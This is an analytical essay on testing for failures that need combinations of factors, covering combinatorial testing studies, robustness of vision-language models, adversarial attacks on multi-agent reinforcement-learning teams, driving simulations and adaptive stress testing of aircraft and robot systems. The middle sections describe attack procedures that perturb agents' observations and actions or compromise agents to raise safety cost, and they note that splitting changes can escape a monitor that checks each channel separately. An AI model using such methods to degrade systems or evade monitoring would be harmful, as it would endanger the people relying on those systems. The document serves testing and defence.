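Few tests are needed because each one covers many combinations. A single run with ten factors covers one combination of settings for each of the 45 pairs of factors. For n factors with v levels each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of settings for any t factors grows in proportion to v^t log n, so it rises much faster with t than with n. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) report in their article *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that 20 factors with five levels each take 444 tests to cover all three-factor combinations and 3,019 to cover all four-factor combinations. With 30 factors, covering all four-factor combinations takes 3,749 tests, only 24% more.

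A failed test in a covering array is harder to interpret than a failed one-factor test. With four levels per factor, a typical row changes seven or eight of the ten factors from the baseline, and any of them may have contributed. The tester has to remove changes until only the necessary ones remain, then run the two-by-two test on those. A factor that causes failure on its own also spoils every row that contains it, because the run fails regardless of the other factors, so it makes sense to run the one-factor tests first, fix or exclude whatever fails, and then run the array.

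### How many factors failures need

Pairwise testing is of little use if most failures need five or six factors at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was developing. For example, a microwave oven controller that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes would have a count of two. The researchers then compared their results with earlier studies of other software.

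The most complex failures in their comparison needed between four and six conditions, depending on the system. The 2010 guide gives the full percentages and adds a study of network security software. Rearranged to show how many failures one-factor tests could not have found, they are:

| Software | One condition | Two conditions | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 68% | 25% | 7% |
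| Medical devices | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Web server | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Web browser | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| Network security | 17% | 45% | 38% |

The top two rows offer some support for one-factor testing, since a single condition was enough for about two thirds of the failures. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service weaknesses, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, the share was 93%. A single condition was also enough for some famous failures. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and a zero in one database field disabled the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

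These figures support running one-factor tests, but not relying on them alone. Once a team has fixed all the single-condition failures, every remaining failure needs a combination of conditions. In the NASA system, those remaining failures made up 32% of the total, and failures that needed only two conditions accounted for 25 of those 32 percentage points, so pairwise testing would be the natural next step. In the network security software, one-factor testing would have missed 83% of the failures. Covering arrays are practical because failures need few conditions, but one-factor testing still misses those that need two.

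Pairwise testing is not always enough either. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker tested 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with planted faults. Pairwise tests detected 53% of the faults, but detecting all of them required tests that covered every combination of values for any five factors.

The percentages may also understate how many conditions failures need. A failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce, so engineers are less likely to diagnose it and researchers are less likely to count it. The medical-device study could use only 109 of 342 recalls because the other records lacked enough detail. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the researchers counted conditions that may not have been necessary where browser and server reports were unclear.

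The evidence is mixed on whether failures become more complex as a product matures. The 2010 guide suggests that they may, because testing and use remove the simple ones. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found no clear difference between products in use and products in development. The medical devices, already in use, had simpler failures than the unfinished browser.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in June 2024, still states that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, though with no guarantee of finding every defect. These studies show that failures often need a combination of factors. None of them examined whether one factor was an agent's behaviour and another its environment, so they do not show how often failures are compound in the sense used here.

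### Evidence from AI models

Ordinary software may fail on few factors because programmers write it that way. In the aircraft software examined in the 2010 guide, 94% of the conditions at 7,685 points where the program chooses between paths depend on one or two variables. A neural network's outputs are not determined by short written conditions like these. Each output can depend on a large part of the input at once, so there is less reason to expect few-factor failures. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes such failures, and that work applying it to deep learning has aimed to cover combinations of factors rather than predict how they interact.

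The closest early evidence on an autonomous agent comes from the Remote Agent, software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report that pairwise tests found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether its planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. But the Remote Agent was an expert system, not a learned model.

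The best recent data are on models that answer questions about pictures. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four such models 1,500 questions. It damaged each picture in 20 ways (five kinds of damage, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in another 20, using misspellings, stray spaces and similar errors that kept the meaning. The models answered the clean version, the 40 versions with only the picture or only the question damaged, and all 400 combinations. If the picture and the question count as one factor each, the 40 versions are one-factor tests.

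Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in the clean version and in all 40 one-factor tests, but got 28.7% of those questions wrong in at least one combination. The newer Qwen3-VL passed the same tests on 658 questions, and got 25.8% of those wrong in at least one combination. In one case, adding either slight blur or a few confused letters left the correct answer, "black", unchanged, but adding both changed it to "brown".

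The failures affected many of the questions but few of the runs. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined runs failed, and an affected question failed in about seven of its 400 combinations. An average over all runs would make the models look almost perfectly robust.

Each question had 400 chances to fail, so some could have failed by luck. A random error once in every 1,000 runs would make about a third of the questions fail at least once. Wan and Wang therefore repeated every recorded Qwen failure. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable successful runs failed when repeated. They also checked 71 of the failures by hand and, after settling disputes over wording and grading, judged 57 to be valid joint failures. Luck and grading errors explain some of the failures, but not most of them.

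The results are stronger evidence against one-factor tests than for pairwise testing, the usual alternative. For pairwise testing, Wan and Wang described each combination by four factors, which were the kind and strength of damage to the picture and the kind and strength of damage to the question. Covering every pair of values from different factors takes 25 tests. On average, a set of these tests found only 53% to 57% of the affected Qwen questions. With the same number of tests, running the strongest combinations first found 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

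The array did poorly because a failure often depended on four factors, the kind and strength of damage to the picture and the kind and strength of damage to the question. The same failure has only two factors if the picture and the question are each treated as one factor with 20 damaged versions as its levels, but pairwise coverage then takes all 400 combinations. The number of factors in a failure depends on how the tester describes the system, and even a failure with few factors can take many tests to find if each factor has many levels.

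The models were small (2.7 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may do better. The experiment also combined two kinds of damaged input and did not include unsafe agent behaviour.

### When one factor is a sequence of actions

To build a covering array, the tester has to list the factors and their levels before the run. Weather, permissions and installed tools are easy to list this way, but an agent's behaviour usually is not, because it unfolds over many steps.

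Suppose an adversarial car chooses one of five actions at each of 20 steps, which gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. If each step counts as a factor, 3,019 tests cover every combination of actions at any four steps. But a dangerous manoeuvre may need the right action at eight particular steps. A random sequence has a one in 5^8, or one in 390,625, chance of getting all eight right, so 3,019 tests would probably miss the manoeuvre.

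The order of events can matter as well as which events occur. The 2010 guide describes a sequence-covering array, a set of tests in which every possible order of any t events appears in at least one test, though other events may come between them. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three. NIST used the method on a laptop system with five peripherals, where the order of connecting the devices, opening the application and running a scan could cause faults. About 7,000 orders were valid and distinct, and the testers ran 19 of them.

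Both kinds of array fix the actions before the run starts, which is a serious limit when the agent has to react to the system under test. A car that cuts in just as the follower looks for a gap has to time its move by what the follower does, and the right moment may change from run to run. Likewise, someone trying to mislead an AI agent will choose the next message after reading the agent's reply.

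A tester can list rules instead of actions, with one factor for each situation and one level for each response to it, but some combinations may go untested because many situations arise only after particular earlier actions. If a run never reaches a situation, the combination still counts as covered even though the response was never tested. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo gave a related warning that combinatorial testing may work less well for real-time software and other software that depends on sequences of events. Testers can still use a covering array to choose the environments, but to find harmful reactive behaviour they need a method that uses the results of earlier steps and runs.

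### Pushing one factor harder

Another defence of one-factor testing is that a large enough change in one factor will cause the failure on its own. In the braking example, a follower that takes longer than about 2.2 s to react hits the leader even when the leader brakes gently, so a tester who kept increasing the reaction time would find a crash without considering hard braking.

Lengthening the delay alone can cause a crash, but not the same one as hard braking in fog. With gentle braking and a 2.3 s delay, the cars meet at a closing speed of about 3 m/s. With hard braking and the 1.5 s delay that fog causes, they meet at 12 m/s. The 2.3 s crash is also less plausible, because it needs a delay about 50% longer than the one in fog. In clear air, harder braking by the lead car causes a crash only at rates that ordinary road cars cannot reach.

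More seriously, the one-factor crash suggests the wrong safety limit. A tester who has seen only gentle braking would conclude that any delay below 2.2 s is safe, and would approve a system whose delay never exceeds 1.5 s. But when the leader brakes hard, the limit is 1.0 s.

For learned models, stronger damage may not expose the same weaknesses as milder damage. The Qwen questions in Wan and Wang's experiment had passed each kind of damage alone at its highest strength, yet more than a quarter failed in some combination. Even among questions that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum strengths, 11% to 14% failed in a weaker combination. Part of the reason is that the stronger version of a misspelled question could have its errors in different places from the weaker version, rather than adding to the same errors.

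A better defence of one-factor testing uses safety margins instead of extreme values. The tester measures how much of the margin each change uses up on its own, adds the losses, and checks whether the total exceeds the baseline margin. This works for the final gap between the cars because the two losses add, so one-factor tests are enough to predict the crash.

The same method fails when the measure is the smallest gap between the cars during the run. The baseline gap is 19 m, hard braking alone reduces it by 9 m, and fog alone reduces it by 8 m. The cars collide when both are present, although adding the two reductions predicts a gap of 2 m. Adding reductions is an easy way to pick combinations worth running, but one-factor tests cannot show whether the combined reduction equals their sum.

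## Measuring how much the combination adds

To find out whether two changes do more together than the sum of their separate effects, a tester has to run every combination, which is called a full factorial design. With two factors at two levels each, this is the two-by-two test, and the interaction contrast measures the excess. With k two-level factors, the design requires 2^k combinations.

A covering array cannot replace a factorial design, because it may mix up different effects. In the four-test array for the coding agent, the only deletion happens in test 4, which runs a destructive command on a live database that has a backup. One of the two tests with a backup therefore fails, and neither of the tests without one does. An analyst could wrongly conclude that backups cause deletions. In that array, a backup exists exactly when the command and the database are both at baseline or both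 changed, so the estimated effect of the backup is identical to the estimated interaction between command and database. Running all eight combinations separates the two effects.

Measuring an interaction also takes more runs than measuring a single effect, because the contrast contains the random error of four measured failure rates instead of two. Suppose that 1% of runs fail at baseline, 4% with unsafe behaviour alone, 6% with a poor environment alone and 15% with both. The contrast is 0.15 − 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.06. With n runs of each combination, its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is √(0.232/n). At 100 runs each, that is 0.048, almost as large as the contrast. The contrast reaches twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking an effect seriously, at about 260 runs of each combination.

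A synergy ratio is the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects. A ratio of 1 means the effects add, and a higher ratio means the joint effect is larger than that sum. In the example above, the two factors raise the failure rate by 3 and 5 points separately and by 14 points together, so the ratio is 14/8 = 1.75. For the two cars in fog, the ratio is 45/45 = 1 if the tester measures the final gap and 29/17, or about 1.7, for the smallest gap.

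The ratio is easy to read but unreliable when the separate effects are small. If neither change alone causes any failures, the ratio is undefined because it divides by zero. Using it also assumes that the joint effect should be compared with the sum of the separate effects. If unsafe behaviour multiplied a 1% baseline failure rate by four and the poor environment multiplied it by six, multiplying the two effects would give a joint rate of 24%. A joint rate of 15% would therefore be higher than adding the effects predicts, but lower than multiplying them predicts.

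### Matched budgets

In studies of deliberate attacks, the budget is a limit on how much the attacker may change. A joint attack that gets a full budget for each factor should beat an attack on either factor alone, even if the effects only add. It is fairer to give every attack the same total budget and let the joint attack divide it between the two factors.

Comparing attacks with the same total budget shows whether splitting the budget between the two factors does more harm than spending it all on one, but not whether the factors interact. Suppose that spending x on either factor does harm √x, and the harms add. Spending a budget of 1 on one factor does harm 1, while spending half on each does 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. The joint attack does more harm because each factor has diminishing returns. To test for an interaction, the tester also has to measure the harm from spending 0.5 on each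 factor alone and check whether the joint harm exceeds the sum of those two harms.

### Disturbing what agents observe and what they do

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) report data in *SAJA* that allow both comparisons. They attacked teams of simulated predators, with three chasing one prey or six chasing two. Each team earned a reward for doing well and had learned by trial and error, using an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates future reward.

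At every time step, the attack picks victims at random and works in two stages:

1. It changes each number in the victims' observations by up to 0.02. It takes 20 small steps, aiming to lower the critic's estimate and push the victims' actions away from what they would have been.
2. The victims choose actions based on the false observations. The attack then changes each number in those actions by up to 0.05, again in 20 steps with the same two aims.

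The first stage searches for the change δ to the true state s that minimises Q(s + δ, μ(s + δ)), where μ is the actor and Q is the critic's estimate. The second stage keeps that false state fixed and searches for the most harmful change to the action. This is easier than choosing both changes at once, but the first stage does not account for the second, so the attack can miss the most harmful pair of changes.

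Guo and colleagues did run the single-factor controls, by switching off one stage at a time. With one, two or three victims in each of four teams, there were 12 settings, and the joint attack left a lower reward than either stage alone in 10 of them. They call this synergy. But the joint attack had both budgets, so additive effects would produce the same pattern. A better check is to compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. For the team that lost the most, whose reward without an attack was 194.66, the losses were:

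| Victims | Observations only | Actions only | Sum | Both | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.31 | 4.15 | 9.46 | 10.03 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 9.25 | 6.99 | 16.24 | 15.04 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 5.46 | 15.32 | 20.78 | 19.28 | 0.93 |

The joint loss exceeds the sum in five of the 12 settings. Guo and colleagues also attacked teams trained for robustness, and the joint loss exceeds the sum in 11 of those 15 settings. Over all 27 settings, however, the average excess is only about 0.2 points of reward. Each average reward comes from 2,500 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the excess is 3 to 4 points in most settings, and no excess reaches two standard errors. The effects of the two stages are close to additive, and the experiment is too noisy to detect a small interaction.

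The observation-only attack was also a weak control. With three victims in the same team, it caused a loss of 5.5 points, while random noise of the same size caused a loss of 14.1. If a single-factor attack is weaker than it could be, the combination may seem to cause harm that one factor could have caused alone. Random noise in both observations and actions caused a loss of 17.4 points, close to the 17.8 expected from adding the separate losses.

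For the matched comparison, Guo and colleagues attacked all three members of this team with five total budgets, from 0.02 to 0.10. They divided each budget between actions and observations in eleven different proportions, from all on actions to all on observations in steps of a tenth, which made 55 settings.

Splitting the attack budget between observations and actions did more harm than using it all on actions. An even split of 0.06 did about as much harm as 0.08 on actions alone, and 0.048 on observations plus 0.012 on actions did about as much as 0.10 on actions alone. But splitting the budget did no more harm than using it all on observations. The even split of 0.06 only roughly matched 0.04 on observations alone, and no joint attack did more harm than an observation-only attack with a larger total budget.

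These figures also allow a rough test for interaction. Applying 0.04 to observations did about as much harm as applying 0.08 to actions, so a unit on observations does about as much harm as two on actions. If harm were proportional to the amount applied and the two effects added, the even split of 0.06 would do as much harm as 2 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.09 on actions. It did about as much as 0.08. The uneven split would do as much harm as 0.108 on actions, and it did about as much as 0.10. These comparisons are approximate, but they show no sign of synergy.

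Guo and colleagues argue that the joint attack is still harder to detect, because its largest single change is 0.03 instead of 0.04. That is true if a monitor checks observations and actions separately for large changes, but not if it adds the changes up. The total is also an odd measure, because each observation in this task has 16 numbers and each action has two, so the same budget alters eight times as many numbers when the attacker applies it to observations instead of actions.

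### Coupling between several agents

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure harm more directly. They study teams that learn to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. Their attack compromises some agents by altering their observations to steer them towards actions that raise the cost.

Their measure of interaction is non-separable safety coupling. Let Q be the predicted safety cost in a given situation, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Then:

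- Δ_joint is Q with all the compromised agents' actions changed, minus Q with none changed.
- Δ_i is Q with only agent i's action changed, minus Q with none changed.
- The coupling is Δ_joint minus the sum of the Δ_i.

For two agents, this is the interaction contrast applied to safety cost.

An attacker can optimise separately, by picking for each agent the action with the largest Δ_i, or jointly, by searching all combinations for the largest Δ_joint. Zhu and colleagues prove that

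best joint value ≥ sum of the best separate values + coupling at the separately chosen actions.

The right-hand side is the real joint effect of the separately chosen actions. The joint search includes those actions among its combinations, so its maximum cannot be lower than their joint effect. In this sense, joint optimisation is never worse. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the joint maximum with the sum of the separate effects, and their result depends on the coupling at the separately chosen actions. The maximum is at least as large as the sum if the coupling is zero or positive, and strictly larger if it is positive.

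Exceeding the sum does not mean that the joint search found anything new. Suppose that two robots work side by side, and each can speed up or drift towards the other. Alone, speeding up adds 3 to the cost and drifting adds 2, so separate optimisation makes both robots speed up, with a sum of 6. The real joint costs might follow either of these patterns:

| | Both speed up | One speeds up, one drifts | Both drift |
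|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Pattern B | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In pattern A, the coupling at the separately chosen actions is +2. The joint optimum of 8 exceeds the sum of the separate harms, but separate optimisation already finds it. In pattern B, the coupling at the separately chosen actions is −1, yet joint search raises the harm from 5 to 9. Joint optimisation finds a more harmful combination than separate optimisation whenever one exists, whatever the sign of that coupling.

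The proof also assumes a perfect search. The actual attack improves the actions in small steps and can stop at a combination that is only locally optimal. It also relies on a critic's predictions, which may be wrong.

In tests on a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, Zhu and colleagues compromised one, two or three of them, chosen at random. The version of their attack that targets cost raised the average safety cost per episode above its level without an attack by these amounts:

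| Training method of the team | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 |

If the agents' effects added, two agents would cause about twice the increase of one, and three agents about three times. Only one of the eight increases is larger than this sum, at 19.1 against 18.0 for WCMASAC with three agents. Costs varied widely between episodes, and the definition of coupling applies to a single moment, not a whole run, so these figures neither show nor rule out positive coupling. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the cost increase at a single step that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but the actual increase may grow more slowly.

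Zhu and colleagues' attack beat the best competing attack that targets cost, for example by 21.4 to 18.6 for MAPPO-Lag with three compromised agents. But their attack also anticipates how the other agents might act to reduce the cost, which could explain part of its advantage. They tested joint selection with and without this feature, but with only one compromised agent. The coupling is then zero by definition, so the higher cost they found must come from something else.

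### From agents to environments

Neither experiment varies behaviour in an environment fixed before the run. Guo and colleagues' attack combines false observations, which resemble a faulty sensor or fog, with altered actions, which resemble unsafe behaviour, but it recalculates both at every step. They measure lost reward, which is at most 9.9%, not harm. Zhu and colleagues define all the factors as agents' actions.

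The proof carries over if an environment configuration takes the place of one agent's action. It then shows that searching behaviour and environment together is never worse than choosing each separately and combining them. The proof assumes that the separate choices are compatible, which is not always true. For example, an AI agent's most harmful action might be a payment, while the most harmful environment might have no payment tool installed. These cannot be combined, so the guarantee does not apply.

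The size of the interaction measured for one pair of factors may not hold for another, so each new pair needs its own measurement. Guo and colleagues found effects that were close to additive, but the walking robot in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* sometimes lost far more speed under two stresses than the sum of its losses under each stress alone.

### Near misses, weather and traffic

Driving simulators allow a direct test of behaviour against environment, because the tester can set the weather and script the other road users. Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, covered three of the four cells in a two-by-two test. Their tool, Foresee, looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. It restarts the simulation a few seconds before each near miss and changes a nearby road user, either by swapping the vehicle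 model or by applying a random steering angle. In effect, this is one-factor testing with each near miss as a new baseline.

Naziri and colleagues started with 120 routes in clear weather and discarded those on which the driving system already failed. This left 103 routes for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser. With ten-second clips and up to four near misses per route, their testing method, Foresee, found about 94 collisions for InterFuser and 28 for TransFuser.

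They report that failures "rarely stemmed from a single extreme factor" and usually came from combinations. Collisions followed moments when the vehicles were more than 150 m apart in one scenario, and less than 3.3 m apart with low relative speeds in another. Foresee's method of selecting near misses gives some support to this claim. For InterFuser, choosing moments by whether the vehicles' paths might cross produced about 0.34 collisions per moment, compared with about 0.09 when choosing by closeness alone.

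However, the claim is not evidence of compound failures. It comes from classifiers that Naziri and colleagues trained afterwards to predict collisions from distance, relative speed and the shortest time to collision. Time to collision depends on distance and closing speed, so the three measurements are not independent causes, and none of them describes the environment. Depending on the scenario, 59% to 88% of the interactions that the classifiers flagged as likely to fail did not fail. No controlled run changed one measurement while holding the others fixed.

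A separate part of the study has better controls. Naziri and colleagues ran clips in heavy cloud, fog and rain and deliberately left the traffic unchanged, so that the weather would be the only difference. Combined with the main experiment, the results for the two driving systems are:

| | Clear weather | Heavy weather |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic unchanged | No failures on the selected routes | 46 collisions in 776 tests (5.9%) |
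| Nearby road user changed | About 122 collisions in 1,811 tests (6.7%) | Not run |

Naziri and colleagues tested each change separately but not both together. If the effects added, about 12.7% of tests with both changes would end in a collision, and a much higher rate would be evidence of an interaction. Another 1,811 tests would take about 15 hours at the average of 30 seconds per clip, compared with more than 215 hours for the main experiments. The baseline would also need to be repeated, because the routes were selected for having passed. Simulated drives vary from run to run, so some of those routes might fail if rerun in clear weather.

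In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) combined weather with changes in traffic. They used a language model to convert accident reports from California into 33 simulated scenes, then expanded each scene into a tree. Each branch adds one element, in a fixed order: weather, other road users, traffic signals, the road users' actions and obstacles. Comparing a scenario with its parent therefore shows the effect of one element when everything above it in the tree is already present. The trees contained 4,373 scenarios. Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 of them on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and recorded 179 collisions.

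Scenarios with two other road users accounted for 62.5% of these collisions, although they were only about half as common as scenarios with one. The collision rate was therefore at least three times as high with two. This is good evidence that a second road user makes a crash more likely, but it doesn't show whether weather has any effect.

Ji and colleagues also report that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog, and conclude that Autoware performs poorly in low visibility and on slippery roads. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the share of runs in such weather. If the runs were divided equally among sun, rain and fog, about 67% of collisions would happen in rain or fog even if the weather made no difference.

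Together, the two percentages imply that at least 36% of the collisions, or about 65, involved both bad weather and a second road user. As with the Pennsylvania injury records, the presence of both factors does not make those crashes compound.

The trees could supply the missing comparison, which needs four matched scenarios for each scene, with one and with two other road users, each in sun and in rain. But Ji and colleagues removed 58% of the scenarios before testing, to avoid spending time on similar ones. If each scenario had been kept or removed independently of the others, only about 3% of these sets of four would still be complete. Restoring and testing the missing scenarios would show how much of the extra risk from a second road user depends on the rain.

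## Setting up a search over actions and environment together

A tester who already knows which action and environment to combine can fill one missing cell of a two-by-two test with a few hours of simulation. Usually, though, the tester has to search for the combination.

In a joint search, the software chooses an environment configuration e once, before the run starts, and an action a_t at every step t. The actions belong to an adversarial agent, such as another driver or a factory worker. The system under test reacts, and the simulator computes the next state:

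s_0 = start(e), and then s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, e).

The state s_t describes everything in the scene at step t, including the system under test. The aim is to choose e and a_0, …, a_{T−1} so as to

maximise the chance or severity of failure, subject to P(e, a_0, …, a_{T−1}) ≥ ε.

P is the probability of that combination in ordinary use, and ε is the lowest probability the tester still accepts as plausible. Without this limit, failures are too easy to produce. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, leaving the other driver no way to avoid a crash.

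Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three goals, writing p for the fixed parameters and i for the inputs that may change during a run:

- Falsification means finding any pair (p, i) that makes the system break its safety requirement.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing pair with the highest probability.
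- Failure probability estimation means working out how often the system fails when pairs occur as they do in ordinary use.

None of these goals requires the failure to be compound. A search may return hard braking in fog when the fog alone was enough to cause the failure, so the tester still has to run the two-by-two test on each failure the search finds.

### Why the search is hard

Some choices are discrete, such as the type of junction, and others are continuous, such as fog density. A search method that adjusts values in small steps cannot move gradually from a roundabout to a motorway. A method that works through a list of options can only handle fog density if it is divided into levels, which may be too coarse.

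The search also picks an action at every step but an environment only once per run, so a run of 20 steps tries 20 actions in a single environment, and the search learns about environments much more slowly. Environments are also harder to judge, because how useful one is for finding failures depends on the actions taken in it. For example, a foggy road looks harmless until the search has learned to brake hard on it.

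Failures are rare, and a search has nothing to guide it if every run returns only "no failure". In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a typical simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 runs, and random testing took an expected 77 hours to produce one fall.

### Adaptive stress testing

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of making choices in sequence. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward.

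Adaptive stress testing treats the tester as the learner and the system under test as part of the world in which the learner acts. The learner's actions are disturbances x, which can include wind, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. A run goes as follows:

1. The simulator resets to a fixed starting state.
2. The learner chooses a disturbance, the system under test responds, and the simulator moves to the next state.
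3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance d, which measures how close the run came to failure.
4. The learner receives a reward, and the run continues until there is a failure or time runs out.

Lee and colleagues define the reward as

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

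The miss distance shows which of two harmless runs came closer to failing, and the logarithms give more reward for more probable disturbances. Adding the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities gives the log probability of the whole sequence. With no discounting, a failing run therefore earns R_E plus the log of its probability, so the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely one.

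This works only if the bonus, R_E, is large enough. Suppose a harmless run has a log-probability of −5 and a miss distance of 20, while a failing run has a log-probability of −40. With R_E = 0, the harmless run scores −25 and the failing run scores −40, so the harmless run ranks higher. With R_E = 100, the failing run scores 60 and ranks higher. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) get the same result with a reward of zero for failure and a very large penalty for running out of time. They warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a failure that is only locally optimal.

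Many simulators do not expose their internal state, so the learner cannot observe s. Lee and colleagues work around this by having the learner choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the learner can use the list in place of the state.

They choose seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a choice the search has tried, and each node is the situation that followed. At a node the search either tries something new or repeats the choice x with the highest value of

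Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the estimated total reward from that point on, N(s) counts visits to the node, and N(s, x) counts how often the search made that choice there. The second term favours choices the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. When the search reaches a new node, it finishes the run with random choices, then uses the result to update every Q along the path. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds new ones to a node only as visits to that node increase.

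Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

### Choosing the environment as the first action

Standard adaptive stress testing keeps the starting state fixed. In a pedestrian-crossing example from Koren and colleagues, the learner controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, but the car always starts 35 m from the crossing at 11.2 m/s. The search will therefore miss any danger that exists only when the car starts closer or faster.

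The simplest remedy is to add one step at the beginning. The policy first chooses e and receives log P(e), the simulator starts from the state that matches e, and the policy then chooses actions as before. A failing run now earns

R_E + log P(e) + Σ log P(a_t | s_t, e).

The last two terms add up to the log of the joint probability of the environment and the actions, so the best failing run is the most likely failing combination. This is the simplest hybrid policy, a single search policy that chooses both environment settings and agent actions. The state must record e, because otherwise the next state would depend on something outside the current one, violating the Markov property. The policy must also choose only settings at the first step and only actions afterwards.

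In the earlier braking example, the follower hits the leader in clear air only if the leader brakes harder than about 13.3 m/s², but in fog 5.7 m/s² is enough. Suppose that 5% of drives are in fog and that, whatever the weather, leaders brake harder than 5.7 m/s² on one drive in 100 and harder than 13.3 m/s² on one in a million. The probability of a crash is then 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ in clear air and 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ in fog, more than 500 times higher. A search with the weather fixed at clear would find only the crash caused by one-in-a-million braking, while a hybrid policy would choose the compound failure because it is more likely.

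If there are several settings, the policy can choose them one at a time. Four settings with ten levels each make 10,000 configurations, which is a lot of branches for one node of a search tree. Choosing the settings in sequence gives each node only ten branches.

A search can also look for compound failures directly. Lee and colleagues describe a differential version of their method, which runs two simulators in parallel and rewards failures that occur in the system under test but not in a comparison system. They designed it to compare a new version with an old one. A tester could instead keep the system the same and simulate the unsafe actions in the poor environment, the unsafe actions in the ordinary environment, and ordinary actions in the poor environment. The search would earn the reward only if the first run failed and the other two did not. Each trial would need three runs instead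 of one, but the search would stop putting effort into failures with a single cause.

### Simulated workers in robot cells

Factories increasingly let people work close to robots, relying on sensors instead of complete fences. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) uses a version of adaptive stress testing to check such workplaces before anyone builds them. The system under test is a robot cell (the robot with its table, fences and sensors), and a simulated worker replaces the disturbances.

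At each step the worker takes one of 30 actions, each combining one of five walking movements with one of six upper-body movements, such as turning left by 45° while bending forward. A separate calculation checks whether the worker's arms could reach the robot. A run is eight actions of 0.2 s each, so there are about 656 billion possible sequences. An unsafe state is any contact between the worker and a moving robot.

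Huck and colleagues left out the likelihood term because they wanted to find hazards, however improbable. Their reward depends on the robot's speed and its distance from the worker.

Three versions of a robot cell each contained one planted flaw: a laser scanner that covered too small an area, a robot whose elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay, or a gap in the fence. Each search method had ten attempts per flaw, with up to 200 runs per attempt. Random search found the flaw in 14 of 30 attempts, while two versions of the tree search found it in 28 and 29.

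A larger experiment followed in Huck, Ledermann and Kröger's *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021). The worker could now also stand still, which raised the number of actions to 36, and had a jointed arm that could reach around barriers. The definition of an unsafe state became stricter. A contact counted only if the robot was moving fast enough for the force to exceed the limit that an international technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, sets for that part of the body. People who had not worked on the method designed six cells with one flaw each. Each search again had ten attempts per cell, this time with up to 320 runs. The average number of runs needed to find the flaw was:

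| Flaw in the cell | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot | 16 | 37 |
| Sensor mat too narrow | 132 (1 miss) | 203 (4 misses) |
| Robot can strike the worker's head | 83 | 116 (1 miss) |
| Robot stops too slowly after the light curtain detects a worker | 15 | 29 |
| Scanner stops only one of two robots | 69 | 174 (2 misses) |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 |

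The tree search was faster in all six cells, but results varied a lot between attempts. Only the last two differences individually exceed two standard errors, though the advantage is clear when the cells are taken together. The tree search missed once, because it kept returning to a collision too gentle to count as unsafe and never found the harder one nearby.

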